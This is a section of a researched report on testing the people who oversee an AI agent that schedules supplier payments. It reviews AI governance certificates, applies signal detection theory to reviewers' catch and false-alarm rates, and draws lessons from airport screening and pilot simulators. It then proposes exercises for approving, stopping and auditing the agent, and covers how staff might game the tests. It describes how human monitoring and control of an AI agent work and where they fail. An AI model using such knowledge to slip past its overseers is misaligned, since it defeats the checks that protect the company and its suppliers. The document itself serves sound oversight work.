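### What current certificates test

Most certificates rely on written questions. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. Its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes a three-hour exam with 100 multiple-choice questions, including case studies. The syllabus covers the foundations of AI governance, relevant laws and standards, and how to govern AI development and use. One sample question is about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. The person who sets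 the invoice agent's limits may need to know that, but a correct answer doesn't show that they could find a dangerous permission in a payment policy.

ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security and risk specialists, offers three AI certificates, each with a 90-question exam. It lists the exam topics in *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* and *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*.

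| Certificate | Content | Closest topic to overseeing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI audit (AAIA) | Governance and risk 33%, operations 46%, audit tools and techniques 21% | Supervising the outputs, impacts and decisions of AI systems |
| AI security management (AAISM) | Governance 31%, risk management 31%, technologies and controls 38% | Human oversight of inputs and outputs, in proportion to risk |
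| AI risk (AAIR) | Risk governance 37%, life cycle risk 21%, risk programme management 42% | Assessing human oversight at critical decision points |

Candidates for the audit certificate must already hold an audit or accountancy qualification, according to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, so the certificate is reasonable evidence that its holder could plan an audit of the invoice agent. But someone who knows how to assess human oversight may still be a poor approver, and ISACA's descriptions don't mention any exercise in which candidates supervise a running agent.

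Some exams for technical staff come closer to testing oversight skills. GitHub's GH-600 exam, for developers who work with coding agents, covers sorting actions by risk, limiting permissions, rollback and finding the causes of failures in logs. Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam GH-600* also lists removing approvals that do little to reduce risk. The exam lasts 120 minutes and may include interactive parts, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Agentic AI Developer*. SecAI+, an AI security exam that CompTIA launched in February 2026, combines multiple-choice and performance-based questions. CompTIA's *SecAI+ Frequently Asked Questions* gives a limit of 60 questions in 60 minutes, which leaves little time to investigate a suspicious action.

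One exam tests people while they direct an agent. *The first hands-on AI Developer Certification* (Garrett-Smith, 2026) describes how candidates instruct an AI model to change real code and then decide whether to accept the result. The examiners plant faults in only some rounds, so a candidate who objects to everything loses marks. Candidates also state how confident they are, and they lose more marks for a mistake if they were confident. A later description, Certificates.dev's *Anyone can say they use AI*, gives the length as 135 minutes and also mentions multiple-choice questions. An AI system reads the whole session, and a human expert signs off the result.

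Counting both missed faults and needless objections is good design, but both descriptions are advertisements for an exam available for preorder, and neither gives evidence that people who score well catch more faults at work. The exam is also for software developers. None of these certificates tests whether someone can supervise an agent that pays suppliers, so the company has to build its own test.

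### Catching more or discriminating better

Suppose the manager gives two reviewers the same 40 requests, 10 of which contain a seeded fault. Reviewer A catches 8 faults and wrongly stops 3 of the 30 good requests. Reviewer B catches 9 faults and wrongly stops 15 good requests. B has the higher catch rate, but catch rate alone is a poor measure of competence because a reviewer who refused every request would catch all 10 faults.

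Signal detection theory separates the ability to distinguish good requests from bad ones from the willingness to say no. It assumes that every request arouses some degree of suspicion, that faulty requests arouse more on average, and that a reviewer stops any request above a personal threshold. The distance between the two averages measures how well the reviewer discriminates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

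The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| False alarm rate | 3 of 30 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Calculation | 0.84 − (−1.28) | 1.28 − 0 |
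| d′ | 2.1 | 1.3 |

B catches more faults because B has a lower threshold and so stops more requests, both good and faulty. The theory predicts that B would catch just 50 per cent of the faults if B stopped only 10 per cent of good requests, as A does, and that A would catch 98 per cent if A stopped half of the good requests.

The better discriminator isn't always the better choice. If an undetected fraud costs $20,000 and a false alarm $50, as before, B would save the company more than A if over about 1 request in 100 were fraudulent. But the manager could do better still by asking A to be more cautious. With d′ unchanged, A could match B's 90 per cent catch rate while stopping only 20 per cent of good requests.

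*Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* reports that measures combining the two rates are common in certifying airport security screeners. But *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) found that d′, one such measure, fell when 31 security officers followed an instruction to flag bags more readily. The instruction should have changed only their threshold, so d′ may be unfair to reviewers like B.

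One alternative allows suspicion to vary more among faulty requests than among good ones:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

If s is 0.6, the value Sterchi and colleagues cite for such tasks, A scores about 2.0 and B about 1.6, so A still leads, but by half as much.

Ten faults are also too few to measure either reviewer's catch rate precisely. The 95 per cent interval for A's rate runs from roughly 49 to 94 per cent because luck has a large effect on a score out of ten. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 50 per cent will still catch 8 or more faults in about one test in 18, and a reviewer with a true rate of 94 per cent will catch 8 or fewer in about one in eight. B's interval is 60 to 98 per cent, so B's one extra catch is very weak evidence that B catches more faults. The evidence for a difference in false alarms is much stronger, with intervals of 3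 to 26 per cent for A and 33 to 67 per cent for B. If A had caught 80 faults out of 100, the interval for A's catch rate would be 71 to 87 per cent.

### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners with seeded faults for many years. A system called threat image projection adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually between 1 and 4 per cent of them. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

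Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. The scores of 474 screeners on these threats predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is far better evidence of validity than any of the certificate issuers provides, although Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

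Practice tests can be informative too. CASRA (2012), a Swiss research centre, reported that screeners who did better on a standardised X-ray test also found more fictional threats at work. CASRA offers the test, so it has an interest in the result.

Buser and colleagues also measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

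kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, a test would need about 170 threats to reach a reliability of 0.8 and almost 390 to reach 0.9. Ten threats would give a reliability of only 0.19. These figures would apply to clerks only if clerks differed from one another about as much as the screeners did, but they are a reason for a company not to discipline anyone over a ten-fault test.

The faults must also be difficult and realistic enough. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of representative threats. Screeners' scores in that study were reliable for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, perhaps because most cabin screeners did so well that their scores barely differed. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*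 (2022), screeners rated a sample of the images and, according to Buser and colleagues, found visible flaws in about a third. If forged test invoices all had the same slightly wrong font, clerks could learn to look for the font rather than for signs of fraud.

The comparison with airports fails in several ways. Screeners see far more bags than a clerk sees requests. If a clerk decides 20 requests a day and 3 per cent of them contain a seeded fault, the clerk will take about eight months to see 100 of these faults. By then the company may have replaced the agent's model, and the new one may make different mistakes. A screener can also judge a bag mainly from its image, while a clerk has to telephone the supplier, so a realistic test needs someone to answer as the supplier.

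### Simulators for pilots and nuclear operators

Simulators can be used for examinations as well as for practice. European airline pilots normally take a proficiency check every six months that includes emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators need a licence, which requires passing a written examination and an operating test, part of it usually in a simulator of their own plant. Once licensed, they take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years.

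We can't easily prove that these checks predict performance in real emergencies, because few of the people who take them ever face one. Some evidence suggests that predictable checks overstate candidates' competence. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Telling a responder to "practise stopping the agent" would likewise remove the hardest part of the job, which is noticing that the agent needs to be stopped.

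A type of aircraft or reactor behaves in much the same way for years, so a simulator can reproduce it and a licence remains good evidence of competence. An agent's behaviour can change whenever the company updates the model or its instructions. Pilots and reactor operators also control the machine themselves, while an approver judges what an agent proposes. No regulator licenses the approver, so the company has to decide what standard they must meet.

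### Override rate, response time and confidence

IMDA suggests two indicators that need no special test. One is the override rate, which is how often people reject or change an agent's actions. A low rate may mean they are approving without thinking. The other is response time, and a short one may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

The word "may" is important. Suppose three clerks each reject 10 of 1,000 requests:

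| Clerk and agent | Faulty requests | Faulty requests stopped | Good requests stopped | Rejection rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk, reliable agent | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| Inattentive clerk, poor agent | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Clerk who rejects at random, reliable agent | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0% |

A clerk's rejection rate depends on the share of requests that are faulty, the clerk's catch rate and the clerk's false alarm rate, so none of the three can be worked out from it alone. Checking the ten rejections would expose the third clerk, but exposing the second would require rechecking approvals. A random sample of 100 of the second clerk's approvals would contain about ten faulty requests, while the same sample from the careful clerk would probably contain none.

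A sudden change in the rejection rate is more informative than its level. If rejections fall from 4 to 1 per cent in a month when nobody has changed the agent, the manager should find out why. But a minimum rejection rate would be a bad target, because it would force clerks who oversee a reliable agent to reject good requests.

A short response time can rule out a telephone call during the review, as in the earlier case of the four-second approval. A long one proves much less, since the clerk may have been doing something else. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers went without typing for 62 per cent of the time on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 43 per cent where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

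IMDA also proposes looking for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, but an outlier may be more careful than the other reviewers. For example, if nine clerks approve changes of bank details in five seconds and a tenth takes four minutes, the tenth may be the only one who phones the supplier to confirm the change.

Asking clerks how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing them. Most of the programmers who missed a defect were confident, and average confidence on tasks with hidden defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 after they saw their first results. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more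 than others, so a manager could not use the ratings to rank clerks.

Assessors can learn from an overseer's stated confidence by scoring it against the result. One common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A clerk who is 90 per cent sure that a forged request is genuine receives a penalty of 0.81, while one who is 60 per cent sure receives 0.36, so the method rewards clerks for knowing when to ask for help.

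### An assessment for the invoice agent

The company could assess each overseer on the part of the job they do.

| Part | Exercise | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Limits (limit-setter) | Predict the payment server's decision on 20 requests, then review a draft policy that contains three dangerous permissions | 18 correct predictions and all three permissions found |
| Approval (approver) | Decide 80 requests over a week, 20 of them with seeded faults of varied difficulty | At least 17 faults caught and no more than 6 good requests stopped |
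| Stopping (monitor and incident responder) | Notice and stop wrong payments in a copy of the system, at an unannounced time in an agreed week | New payments blocked within five minutes of the first clear sign, the wrong ones held before 17:00, and logs saved before any restart |
| Recovery (incident responder) | Correct one supplier's account number after colleagues have edited other records, and ask a stand-in for the bank to recall a payment | The right number restored within an hour, no colleague's edit lost, and an accurate list of what nobody can undo |
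| Reconstruction (auditor) | Explain three payments from the logs and the bank statement, when one payment has no log entry | The correct account of each payment as far as the records allow, the missing entry found, and no unsupported conclusions |

The approval test has 20 faults because a test with 10 would let too many weak reviewers through. With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, a clerk whose true catch rate is 70 per cent would pass 38 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, the same clerk would pass 11 per cent of the time, while a clerk with a true catch rate of 90 per cent would pass 87 per cent of the time. The manager can then add the results of later practice sessions until each clerk has been tested on about 100 faults.

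Some mistakes should fail a candidate whatever their total score. For example, an approver who records a supplier's new account number without telephoning the supplier should fail even if the number turns out to be correct, because they skipped the most important check. A person who does two jobs should have to pass the part for each job separately, because a good score on limits doesn't make up for a bad one on stopping the agent.

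The stopping exercise deserves priority. Sims, in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*, reports a 2026 poll in which 59 per cent of professionals in fields such as audit and security did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. The company could find out its own stopping time with one timed exercise.

These pass marks are judgements that no study has tested. The company should first try the assessment on clerks with a good record. If these clerks fail, the problem is probably the approval screen or the test.

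The clerk's manager wants the queue cleared quickly, and the trainer wants the training to look successful, so neither should set or mark the test. The company's auditor could assess the approvers, and an outside accountant could assess the auditor. Two assessors should mark each exercise separately before comparing their marks, since they may disagree about whether it meets criteria such as "no unsupported conclusions".

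Everyone should repeat their part once a year, and the stopping exercise every six months. Some events should trigger an earlier reassessment:

- The agent gains a tool or a new kind of action: limits, approval and stopping.
- The company changes the model or the approval screen: approval.
- The company changes its bank or payment software: stopping and recovery.
- The log format changes: reconstruction.
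- An overseer returns after three months away, or misses a serious fault in live work: that person's part.

### Gaming and covert tests

Clerks who know they will be tested may prepare for the test instead of the job. They may warn one another that a certain supplier's invoices are fake, or keep requests open so their response times look respectable. Managers can also cheat by choosing easy faults for the test that make the department look good.

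Replacing faults regularly makes warnings less useful. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10 per cent of its fictional threats every year. According to Garrett-Smith, Certificates.dev goes further by generating each exam afresh. But two candidates may then face faults of very different difficulty, as participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. The company could instead draw from a large pool of faults and use earlier results to balance the difficulty of each test.

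Seeding faults in live work also raises an ethical problem, because it deceives staff. The airport's screeners knew that the system monitored them, but not which bags contained fictional threats. A similar arrangement would be fair to clerks. The company should tell them that seeded faults exist, how it will use the results, who will see them and how to challenge them, and keep only the faults' timing and content secret. Completely secret testing might better show how clerks normally work, but clerks who discovered it could reasonably feel trapped, and employment or privacy law may restrict it. The airport scores predicted covert test results even though screeners knew about the monitoring, which weakens the case for secrecy.

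The test must not harm anyone outside the company either. The payment server should identify seeded requests by a mark hidden from the clerk and discard them even if the clerk approves them. If the clerk correctly telephones Harrow Paper about a fictional change of bank details, the supplier may think someone is impersonating it. The company can avoid this by asking some suppliers for consent, or by creating fictional suppliers whose telephone numbers reach an assessor.

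A clerk who misses a seeded fault should learn about it while they still remember the decision. One miss should lead to feedback and practice. Removing someone from the job needs much more evidence, unless they knowingly skipped a required check.

### Assessing a team

An assessor can't tell from individual scores how well overseers work together. Suppose two clerks each catch 80 per cent of forged changes, and either can block a change. If their misses are unrelated, 4 per cent of forgeries will get past both. If they find the same forgeries difficult, as many as 20 per cent could. The pair could do even worse if each relaxes because the other is also checking. To measure their joint performance, the assessor has to send the same seeded faults through both clerks in the normal way and count how many get past both.

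Airlines and nuclear plants assess crews as well as individuals, because a crew can fail even when every member knows the procedure. A company whose AI agent schedules payments could do the same with an exercise that involves several jobs. For example, a supplier reports a suspicious email to one clerk in the morning, and another clerk takes over at noon. At 14:00, the agent proposes new bank details for that supplier, and by 16:00 it has scheduled payments to the new account.

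The assessor would record whether the warning was passed on at the handover, who noticed the connection, who had the authority to pause the agent, and when someone called the bank. The team passes if it holds the payments before 17:00. The assessor should still note what each person did, because an excellent incident responder can secure a pass even when a monitor has missed every sign, and that responder may be away during a real incident.
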